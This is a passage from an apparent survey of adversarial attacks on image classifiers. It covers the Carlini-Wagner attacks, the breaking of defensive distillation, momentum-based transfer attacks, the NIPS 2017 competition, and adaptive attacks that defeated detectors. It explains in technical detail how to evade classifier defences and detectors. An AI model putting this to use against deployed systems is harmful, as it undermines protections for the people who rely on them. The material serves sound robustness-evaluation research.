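Rounding can undo a very small perturbation. When it did, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, and this repair never failed. They also proposed starting gradient descent from several random points near the original image to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum.

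The search over c has to be done separately for every image. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best c ranged from 2^−11 to 2^5, a factor of 65,536, with adversarially trained networks often needing higher values. Some evaluations still fix c. *MadNet* (2019) lists results for "CW" on CIFAR-10 at three fixed values, and one of the compared models has a reported robustness of 84.3% at c = 0.001, 63.5% at 0.01 and 41.1% at 0.1. The 84.3% figure is a poor measure of the model's robustness, since a larger c more than halved it.

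The search also makes the attack slow. In the comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps, or 400,000 queries, for one image and one target. Many of these steps were a precaution, since in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps. They didn't publish exact running times because they had optimised some attacks more than others, but they estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than BIM. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to attack 1,000 images with the L2 version. Their own attack, DDN, which doesn't search for c, took less than 10 minutes.

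### The L0 and L∞ versions

L0 counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner got around this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. At first the attack could change any pixel. After each successful run, they multiplied each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much that change had helped. They then restored the least useful pixel to its original value and fixed it there. They stopped when the L2 attack could no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. Choosing which pixel to restore by the size of its change alone led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

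An earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), works in the opposite direction. It starts with no changed pixels and repeatedly adds the pair that seems most helpful, setting those pixels to an extreme value. Because JSMA never undoes an earlier change, it can end up with many unnecessary ones.

The L∞ norm has a gradient, but a poor one, because it depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel value has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The penalty pushes the first down and ignores the second, which may then grow past 0.5 and become the only one that counts. Gradient descent can swap back and forth like this without making progress. The L∞ attack replaces the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

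minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum, over all pixel values, of the amount by which each change exceeds τ

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from there. It stops when it can't find one. Reaching a change of 0.013 takes about 41 reductions. Both attacks also start with a very small c and double it until they succeed.

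### Comparison with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They modified FGSM and BIM to search for the smallest ε that worked, so that all the attacks returned distances. These are the averages for CIFAR-10:

| Norm and attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Carlini-Wagner | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
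| L0: JSMA (better of two versions) | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| L2: Carlini-Wagner | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2: DeepFool | 0.85 | – | – |
| L∞: Carlini-Wagner | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L∞: BIM | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| L∞: FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed L2 changes five times as large as the new attack's. DeepFool is untargeted, so it appears only in the first column. The new attack's L2 advantage was smaller on MNIST (1.36 against 2.11) and ImageNet (0.32 against 0.91). In L0, the new attack changed between a sixth and a third as many pixels as JSMA on CIFAR-10. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it would have had to examine about 2^36 pairs of pixel values at each step.

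Earlier attacks left much less room for improvement in L∞. BIM also succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, and its changes were nearly the same size as the new attack's for random targets and 15% smaller for the easiest targets, so the abstract's claim that the new attacks are "never worse" is not quite right. The new L∞ attack did clearly better on harder problems. For example, it needed a change of 0.01 to move an ImageNet picture into the class the network considered least likely, while BIM needed 0.03. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the new attack, BIM and FGSM all averaged 0.004.

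Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could get an ImageNet picture classified as any class they chose by flipping the last bit of its pixel values, a change of 0.004, or one level out of 255. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, but a random target class took about 1.5 levels and the least likely class about 2.5, which is still invisible.

### How defensive distillation works

Distillation normally compresses a large network into a smaller one, by training the small network to reproduce the large one's outputs. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues turned it into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They kept both networks the same size and relied on a parameter called the temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax:

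p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_C/T))

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 10 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.99995 at T = 1 but only 0.52 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its output probabilities as new, "soft" labels.
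3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

A soft label contains more information than an ordinary one. For a badly written 7, it might give a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. Papernot and colleagues argued that training on such labels would stop the network from becoming overconfident and make its output vary more smoothly around the training images, so an attacker would need to alter an image more.

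Early tests of defensive distillation ran JSMA on 100 images with nine targets each and let it change at most 112 input values. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The defence also needed no adversarial examples for training and did not slow the network down in use. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM, cutting its success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at ε = 0.3.

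### Why the older attacks failed

The last step of the procedure accounts for most of this apparent robustness. To be confident at T = 100, a network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual, such as 1,000 and 0 instead of 10 and 0. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer divides these logits by 100. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits on MNIST summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

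With logits of 1,000 and 0, the wrong class has a probability of about 10^−434. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers much below 10^−45, so the computer rounds this to zero and the correct class's probability to one. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then both zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the original image.

Larger logits do not make a network more robust. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the largest logit the largest for every input, so no label changes and every adversarial example still works. The only effect is that the attacker's gradient disappears, which is a clear case of gradient masking.

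The original results already showed a sign of the problem. The average gradient was below 10^−40 for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on the network distilled at T = 100, compared with 8 on the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues, who computed in 32-bit arithmetic, interpreted the small gradients as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

Distillation stopped the two versions of JSMA for different reasons. The version in the original evaluation uses gradients of the softmax output, which vanish in a distilled network. The other uses gradients of the logits, which survive, but it weights changes in all logits equally. It may reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises another class's logit by 15, even when that class is too unlikely to affect the label. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences by multiplying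 the logits by 100.

A small change was enough to make JSMA work against defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T before the softmax to restore the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack produced the intended misclassification on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. They warned that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Even so, distillation had reportedly reduced JSMA's success to 0.45%, and it offered no protection against the modified version.

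The same division does not revive FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The new attacks on distilled networks

The margin loss works directly on the logits and never passes through the softmax, so large logits cannot make its gradient vanish. All three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on 100% of images against networks distilled at T = 100. The average distances for random targets were:

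| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The success rates of 0.5% and 100% were measured under different limits, since JSMA had to stop after changing 112 pixels and the new attacks had no limit. A minimum-norm attack with no limit should succeed almost always, so the distance between the original and altered images is more informative. These distances confirm that the defence had failed, because the L0 attack on the distilled MNIST network needed to change only 19 pixels for a random target and 36 for the hardest one, both far below 112.

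Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That fits the MNIST figures better than those for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances nearly doubled. Even so, the average L∞ distance on CIFAR-10 was only 0.023, or about six levels out of 255, and that was for targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones.

Carlini and Wagner also tested the effect of temperature by training MNIST networks at T from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as T rose, as in the original work. The average distance found by their L2 attack had a correlation of −0.05 with temperature, so raising the temperature made JSMA fail more often without making the network harder to fool.

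Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using gradients from the defended network, by computing adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them. An example that only just crosses the first network's decision boundary may not cross the second's, so they raised the confidence parameter κ to make the first network misclassify the examples with higher confidence. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20. When the target was a distilled network, reaching 100% required κ = 40.

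Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence run a strong attack directly on the defended network and also test whether high-confidence adversarial examples transfer to it from an undefended one. But raising the confidence parameter κ requires a larger perturbation, so a transfer rate can refute a claim about a particular perturbation budget only if the distance is reported with it.

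In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (May 2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that both kinds of attack could evade their defence and named gradient masking as a cause. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1. It runs the first network many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off, measures how much the outputs vary, and uses that variation to train the second network to assign suspicious inputs to an extra "outlier" class. This lowered accuracy on MNIST by about one point, from 98.41% to 97.28%. Transfer attacks were about as effective as white-box attacks, which suggests that masking was no longer the main source of the defence's resistance. But an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's could still succeed with κ between 2 and 2.5, and Papernot and McDaniel described their evaluation as preliminary.

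Carlini and Wagner's attack became a routine test in defence papers, and in 2017 they used it to defeat ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

### Two attacks called "CW"

Many later results tables have a column headed "CW" or "C&W" that does not contain the attack described above. It contains PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. The two have little in common beyond that loss:

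| | Original L2 attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Minimum-norm | Fixed-budget |
| Result for each image | A distance | Success or failure at one ε |
| Usual norm | L2 | L∞ |
| How it limits the change | Distance term weighted by c | Clipping to the budget |
| Update | Adam on the variable w | Sign of the gradient |
| Search over c | Yes | No c to search for |

The second usage goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues in 2017, who optimised Carlini and Wagner's loss with PGD and labelled the results "CW", or "CW+" for κ = 50. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) calls a 30-step version "C&W∞", and *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the same name for PGD with its loss replaced by Carlini and Wagner's. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) uses the more helpful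 name "PGDCW". Other papers have kept the original meaning, including *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which distinguishes CW2, CW∞ and CW0 by norm, and *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024).

The substitution is reasonable because measuring robust accuracy at 8/255 in L∞ calls for a fixed-budget attack, and PGD with a margin loss is one. But a table that lists PGD and "CW" side by side may appear to report two independent tests when they are two versions of the same one. On Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 45.8% under PGD-20 and 46.8% under the 30-step "CW". On their MNIST network, it was 93.2% under PGD and 94.0% under "CW", with 40 steps each. In both cases the second attack was slightly weaker and added little. The margin loss sometimes makes the attack stronger. For a network trained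 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* lists accuracy of 56.61% under PGD-20 and 54.47% under C&W∞.

How much the distinction can matter is clearest in the work of Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, who describe PGD with the margin loss as the way most defence papers implement CW. They studied label smoothing, which, like distillation, trains a network on softened labels. In their strongest setting, the correct one of ten classes had a target probability of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. They compared the resulting CIFAR-10 network with one trained on PGD examples:

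| Attack | Norm and budget | Label smoothing | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | L∞, 8/255 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD-20, margin loss ("PGD-CW") | L∞, 8/255 | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| PGD-20, margin loss, 20 restarts from chosen points | L∞, 8/255 | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| Original CW, starting from the test image | L2, 140/255 | 37.83% | 43.14% |
| Original CW, starting from a black image | L2, 140/255 | 8.49% | 42.12% |

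In the first two rows, label smoothing appears to be a much better defence than adversarial training, and the "CW" result seems to confirm the PGD result. The original attack reverses the ranking, but the comparison is imperfect because the norms differ and Fu and colleagues fixed c at 0.1 instead of searching for it. The third row allows a cleaner comparison with the second, since it uses the same norm, budget, loss and number of steps and changes only the starting points and the number of restarts. The label-smoothed network's accuracy falls from 74.10% to 0.15%, so the earlier attack had missed adversarial examples that existed. The network trained on PGD examples loses less than two percentage points under the same change.

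The margin loss was therefore not the deciding factor for the label-smoothed network. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) similarly reports that the number of restarts mattered much more than the choice of loss for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, however, changing the loss helped more than adding restarts when the number of gradient evaluations was the same.

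Readers can usually identify the attack in a table from its reported settings. An average distance, a value of c or a number of binary search steps indicates the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Accuracy at a stated ε, with a step size and a step count such as 30, indicates PGD with the margin loss.

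## Momentum and attacks that transfer to unseen models, 2017 onwards

BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack fool almost any undefended network whose gradients they use, but their adversarial examples often fail on other networks. This weakens transfer attacks, which compute examples on a surrogate model and use them against a different one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, made a small change to BIM that roughly doubled its success against unseen models. They called the new attack the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, which defence papers usually list as MI-FGSM or MIM.

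### A running sum of gradients

BIM bases each step on the current gradient alone. MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of past gradients and follows the sign of that sum. The idea comes from ordinary optimisation, where momentum helps an algorithm to get past small bumps and narrow valleys. For an L∞ budget ε and T steps, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, x_0 = x, with a running sum g_0 = 0 and a step size α = ε/T.
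2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, x_t, and divide it by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
3. Multiply the running sum by a decay factor μ and add the new gradient: g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L / ‖∇L‖_1.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sum's sign: x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}).
5. Return to step 2 until all T steps are complete.

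T steps of size ε/T can't add up to more than ε, so the attack stays within the budget without clipping.

The division in step 2 stops one long gradient from outweighing many short ones in the sum. Gradients can grow enormously during an attack, as Carlini and Wagner had found with cross-entropy. BIM does not need the division because it uses only the sign of each gradient, which does not depend on the gradient's length.

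The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose weight. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM. With μ = 0.5 a gradient has an eighth of its original weight after three more steps, and with μ = 1 the running sum weights all the gradients so far equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, and success against unseen networks peaked at around μ = 1. Ten steps take 20 queries, as with BIM.

For an L2 budget, the attack follows the running sum itself instead of its sign, with every step scaled to length α:

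x_{t+1} = x_t + α · g_{t+1} / ‖g_{t+1}‖_2

A targeted attack accumulates gradients of the loss for the target class and subtracts each step instead of adding it, because lowering that loss makes the model more likely to predict the target class.

### Getting past a dip, and overshooting a peak

A loss with one variable shows what momentum is for. Suppose an input value starts at 0, the budget is 1, and the loss rises to 0.4 at x = 0.4, falls to 0.2 at x = 0.6, and then rises to 0.6 at x = 1. The slope is always 1 or −1, and the model misclassifies the input when the loss exceeds 0.5. With μ = 1 and four steps of 0.25, the two attacks move like this:

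| Step | BIM: point after the step | Momentum: running sum | Momentum: point after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

At x = 0.5 the slope is negative, so BIM turns back, and it would keep alternating between 0.25 and 0.5 however many steps it took. The running sum is still positive after the third gradient, so the momentum attack continues through the dip and reaches a loss of 0.6. FGSM would also succeed here, because its single step of length 1 jumps over the dip.

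Momentum does worse than BIM on the two-variable loss from the discussion of BIM, J = 2a − 2a² + b, where the budget is again 1 and the model errs when J exceeds 1.2. BIM reached (0.5, 1), where J = 1.5. With μ = 1 and the same four steps of 0.25, momentum gives:

| Step | Normalised gradient | Running sum | Point after the step | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.625 |
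| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.17, 0.83) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1.17, 1.83) | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.125 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 2.33) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The best value of a is 0.5, where the gradient with respect to a is zero and BIM stops changing it. The momentum attack has accumulated a sum of 1.17 by then, so it moves a past 0.5. It ends at the same point as FGSM, and no point along the way exceeds the threshold. Within two more steps of the same size, with clipping, a would move back far enough for the attack to succeed.

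Changing μ to 0.5 reverses both results. In the first example, the attack turns back at the dip and fails, while in the second it reaches (0.5, 1) and succeeds. Momentum therefore does not always strengthen an attack, and no single decay factor suits every loss surface.

### Transfer success as a measure of strength

Dong and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ budget of 16 levels out of 255, ten steps for the iterative attacks and μ = 1. Three of their seven networks came from ensemble adversarial training, the defence by Tramèr and colleagues that computes some of its training examples on other networks. These are the shares of images that each network misclassified when Inception v3 was the surrogate:

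| Network | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, ensemble-trained (two versions) | 11.3%, 10.9% | 7.5%, 6.4% | 15.1%, 15.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum made no difference to white-box success on Inception v3. On the other three surrogates, success was either equal to BIM's or 0.1 points lower, as on Inception-ResNet v2 (99.5% against 99.6%). These results don't support the paper's claim that momentum also raises white-box success rates, at least compared with BIM. They also test the claim poorly, because BIM already succeeded almost every time on undefended networks at such a large perturbation budget.

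Transfer success and white-box success measure different things. BIM's success rate is 28 points higher than FGSM's on the surrogate but lower on every other network in the table. A transfer rate also depends on the surrogate. MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 with 69.8% of the examples computed on Inception-ResNet v2, but with 53.6% of those computed on ResNet-152.

Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that BIM overfits to the surrogate, much as a model can fit its training data too closely and then do badly on new data. In their account, BIM climbs into small regions of high loss that other networks do not share. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, BIM's transfer success gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Successive updates also pointed in more similar directions with momentum, which may help the attack leave these small regions.

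A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that steady directions produce larger perturbations. In the one-variable example, BIM uses half the budget and momentum uses all of it. Both perturbations satisfy the same L∞ limit, but a change that pushes more pixel values to that limit has a greater L2 length and may transfer better for that reason alone. Momentum also helped in their tests with an L2 budget (67.6% against 39.9% from Inception v3 to Inception v4), but those tests do not rule out this explanation. Steps of fixed length move the image less far overall when they change direction, so BIM's perturbations were probably shorter there too.

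### Attacking several surrogates at once

If overfitting to one surrogate is the problem, using several should help. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of K networks, with weights w_k that add up to one, and attacked the result as if it were a single network:

z(x) = w_1 · z^(1)(x) + … + w_K · z^(K)(x)

The loss is the cross-entropy of the surrogates' averaged logits, and the rest of MI-FGSM stays the same. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through every surrogate.

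They tested this by holding out one of the four ordinary networks and attacking the other three together. MI-FGSM fooled the held-out network on 69.6% to 87.9% of images, 18 to 22 percentage points more than with the best single surrogate. Averaging the logits worked best in every case, beating averaging the probabilities by 3 to 5 points and averaging the losses by 4 to 9.

Ensemble-trained networks were harder to fool but still vulnerable. With the six other networks as surrogates and 20 steps, MI-FGSM fooled the held-out network on 23.3% to 40.3% of images, about twice as many as BIM. The surrogates included the other two ensemble-trained networks, so the attacker had access to networks similar to the target. Targeted transfer was much harder. Even with a budget of 48 levels, three times the usual size, MI-FGSM produced the intended label on 11.4% to 17.6% of images for ordinary networks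 and on less than 1% for ensemble-trained ones.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

MI-FGSM became well known by winning a contest at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google Brain organised the contest so that independent teams would test each other's work. The final round had 91 entries in the track for untargeted attacks, 65 in the track for targeted attacks and 107 in the track for defences.

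Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished images and then every defence on the altered images. They drew the L∞ budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels for each batch of 100 images, and gave each program 500 seconds per batch. The attacks could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer. An attack scored a point each time a defence misclassified one of its images or, in the targeted track, gave the chosen label.

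The Tsinghua team that developed MI-FGSM came first in all three tracks. Its untargeted entry ran ten steps with μ = 1 on the averaged logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. It caused errors in 78.2% of image-defence pairs, compared with 77.7% for the runner-up and 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. The runner-up would have ranked above the winner if entries had been judged by their lowest success rate against any single defence, which was 34.1% for the runner-up and 13.6% for the winner.

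The targeted entry used a different update, which divided each gradient by its standard deviation, rounded the running sum to whole numbers and limited the results to between −2 and 2. Each update therefore left a pixel value unchanged or moved it by one or two steps. The team had seen no transfer of targeted examples, so it attacked several widely used networks directly, presumably expecting many defences to build on them. The entry won with 40.2%, against 36.9% for the next team. This result probably reflects how many defences shared the same networks more than it reflects transfer to unfamiliar ones.

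The defence results show that an average over attacks can be misleading. The winning defence, which used a neural network to remove adversarial noise before classification, classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly, but only 11.8% under the most damaging single attack. The entry in 24th place had the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%. An ensemble-trained network that the organisers supplied as a baseline averaged 77.3% but fell to 1.9% against its most damaging attack, perhaps because attackers could use the same network as a surrogate.

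### What a momentum column in a defence paper tests

A column headed "MIM" or "MI-FGSM" can describe two different tests. One is a white-box attack, much like BIM or PGD, computed on the defended model itself. Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, ran this test on networks that learn one-variable curves in place of ordinary weights, and on conventional networks for comparison. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255 in L∞, PGD and MIM both reduced the accuracy of all six networks to 0%, so the MIM results added nothing to the PGD results.

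Their MNIST results, at 32/255 with 40 steps for PGD and MIM, differ more:

| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | PGD | MIM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, medium | 29.88% | 42.72% | 14.78% |
| Convolutional, large | 31.28% | 39.64% | 18.89% |
| Fully connected, large | 1.64% | 0.42% | 0.00% |

MIM was weaker than PGD on the two convolutional networks and slightly stronger on the fully connected one. With μ = 1, old gradients keep their full weight, so a pixel value that has moved in one direction for many steps may need almost as many opposing gradients to reverse. That could explain the weaker results, though Alter and colleagues did not test it. On the medium convolutional network, MIM alone would overestimate robust accuracy by at least 28 percentage points. APGD, the main attack in AutoAttack, also uses momentum but adjusts its step size during the attack.

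If the authors computed the examples on another model, the column measures resistance to transfer. That is a legitimate threat to test, but a much weaker one for most current defences. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, attacked adversarially trained ImageNet networks at 4/255 in L∞, with an ordinary WideResNet as the surrogate for MI-FGSM. They compared the success rates with those of AutoAttack, which had white-box access:

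| Adversarially trained target | MI-FGSM, transferred | AutoAttack, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.28% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.68% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50 | 1.34% | 42.87% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.49% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L | 0.56% | 25.98% |

The transferred attack missed nearly all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. The ranking of the networks also differed between the two attacks, with ResNet-18 looking more robust than ResNet-50 in the first column and less robust in the second. A defence that keeps almost all its accuracy against a transferred attack may still be easy to break with white-box access.

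The choice of surrogate explains part of the failure. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates instead, success against robust targets rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points across the attacks they tested. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change lowered success by 35.2 points. A transfer test of an adversarially trained defence should therefore include a similarly trained surrogate, and its result means little if the paper does not name the surrogate.

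Other choices make transfer look easier than it is in practice. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that attackers often have the target's training data or know its number of classes, which inflates transfer scores. Many evaluations also skip the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier would apply. When Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) restored these steps in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, average accuracy on one set of BIM examples rose from 86.16% to 87.79%.

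### Stronger transfer attacks

MI-FGSM is no longer a strong transfer attack by itself, but many newer attacks build on it. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested over a hundred methods with an L∞ perturbation limit of 16/255. Most used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The table gives misclassification rates for a selection of these methods. The first column is an average over the twelve other networks and defences in the test, and HGD is the denoiser that won the defence track in 2017.

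| Attack | Average, surrogate excluded | HGD | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 21.7% | 5.9% | 39.7% |
| FGSM | 28.7% | 8.8% | 40.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 33.1% | 17.9% | 40.6% |
| DIM | 45.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 48.8% | 47.5% | 41.9% |
| MEF | 75.7% | 86.7% | 47.6% |
| DRA | 85.8% | 93.2% | 70.8% |
| OPS | 90.4% | 98.1% | 60.9% |

DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, and MEF searches for broad, flat regions of high loss. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, while OPS combines random image transformations with random perturbations. Several of these methods compute many gradients per step, so ten steps can require far more computation than MI-FGSM's 20 queries.

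The last column is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including any that the network would have got wrong without an attack. This probably explains why even BIM appears to succeed 39.7% of the time, and why the first five attacks have almost the same success rate. The HGD column is more informative. That defence looks strong against MI-FGSM but fails almost completely against OPS.

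Some newer methods are no improvement on older ones. AI-FGTM, which replaces plain momentum with the Adam optimiser, averaged 36.3% with the surrogate included, below MI-FGSM's 38.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons in the original papers. The exact form of momentum seems to matter little once an attack transforms its inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests at 8/255, the best combinations for three kinds of momentum reduced average accuracy to 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%.

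Adding surrogates still improves transfer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the average misclassification rate under MI-FGSM rose from 27.7% with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate to 52.2% with four surrogates. Both averages cover only the nine targets that were not surrogates in either test.

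## Defences that passed the standard attacks and then fell, 2017 to 2026

The denoiser that won the defence track at NIPS 2017 had been tested only against attackers who could not see it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested it on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of only 2 levels out of 255. With the denoiser, the classifier kept 75% accuracy against adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier. But the denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can join it to the classifier and compute gradients through both. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the combined network, accuracy fell to 0%.

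From 2017 onwards, researchers defeated dozens of defences with adaptive attacks, which they designed after each defence was complete, knowing how it worked. Most of these defences had passed the usual tests of their day. Projected gradient descent (PGD) was already a standard attack, and the only new element was knowledge of the defence.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 many researchers had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know there is a detector, one who knows its type but not its parameters, and one who knows everything.

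Some detectors failed even against the first attacker when the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack replaced FGSM and JSMA. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from the simpler attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images. Another detector worked on MNIST only because attacks leave faint marks on the black border around the digits. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and on them the detector found no difference between original and adversarial images.

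Other detectors worked until the attacker took them into account. One added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and caught 98.5% of the Carlini-Wagner examples computed on the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new classifier directly, they succeeded on every image, and the average L2 distance from the original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

A separate detector needs a little more work, because the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Let z_1 to z_10 be the classifier's logits and D the detector's output, which is positive for a suspicious image. Carlini and Wagner built a combined classifier with an eleventh logit:

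z_11 = (D + 1) · max(z_1, …, z_10)

Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 8. If D is 0.5, the eleventh logit is 12 and the combined label is "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the eleventh logit is 4 and the combined classifier keeps the ordinary label. So the usual attack on this combined classifier also has to evade the detector. The formula keeps the eleventh logit on the same scale as the others, so a single constant c can work for the whole objective. The attack again succeeded on every image.

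The hardest detector to beat ran the classifier 30 times with random neurons switched off (dropout) and rejected images whose predictions varied too much. It still caught 60% of the examples from the combined-classifier attack, because it measured variation using probabilities instead of logits, so no value of c worked well. An evaluator who stopped after this one adaptive attack would have reported a useful detector. Carlini and Wagner then added up the margin losses of several copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

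Dropout made the attack harder. On MNIST, the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, and the changes to the images were becoming noticeable. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

### Three kinds of gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven depended on gradient masking, which took three forms. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

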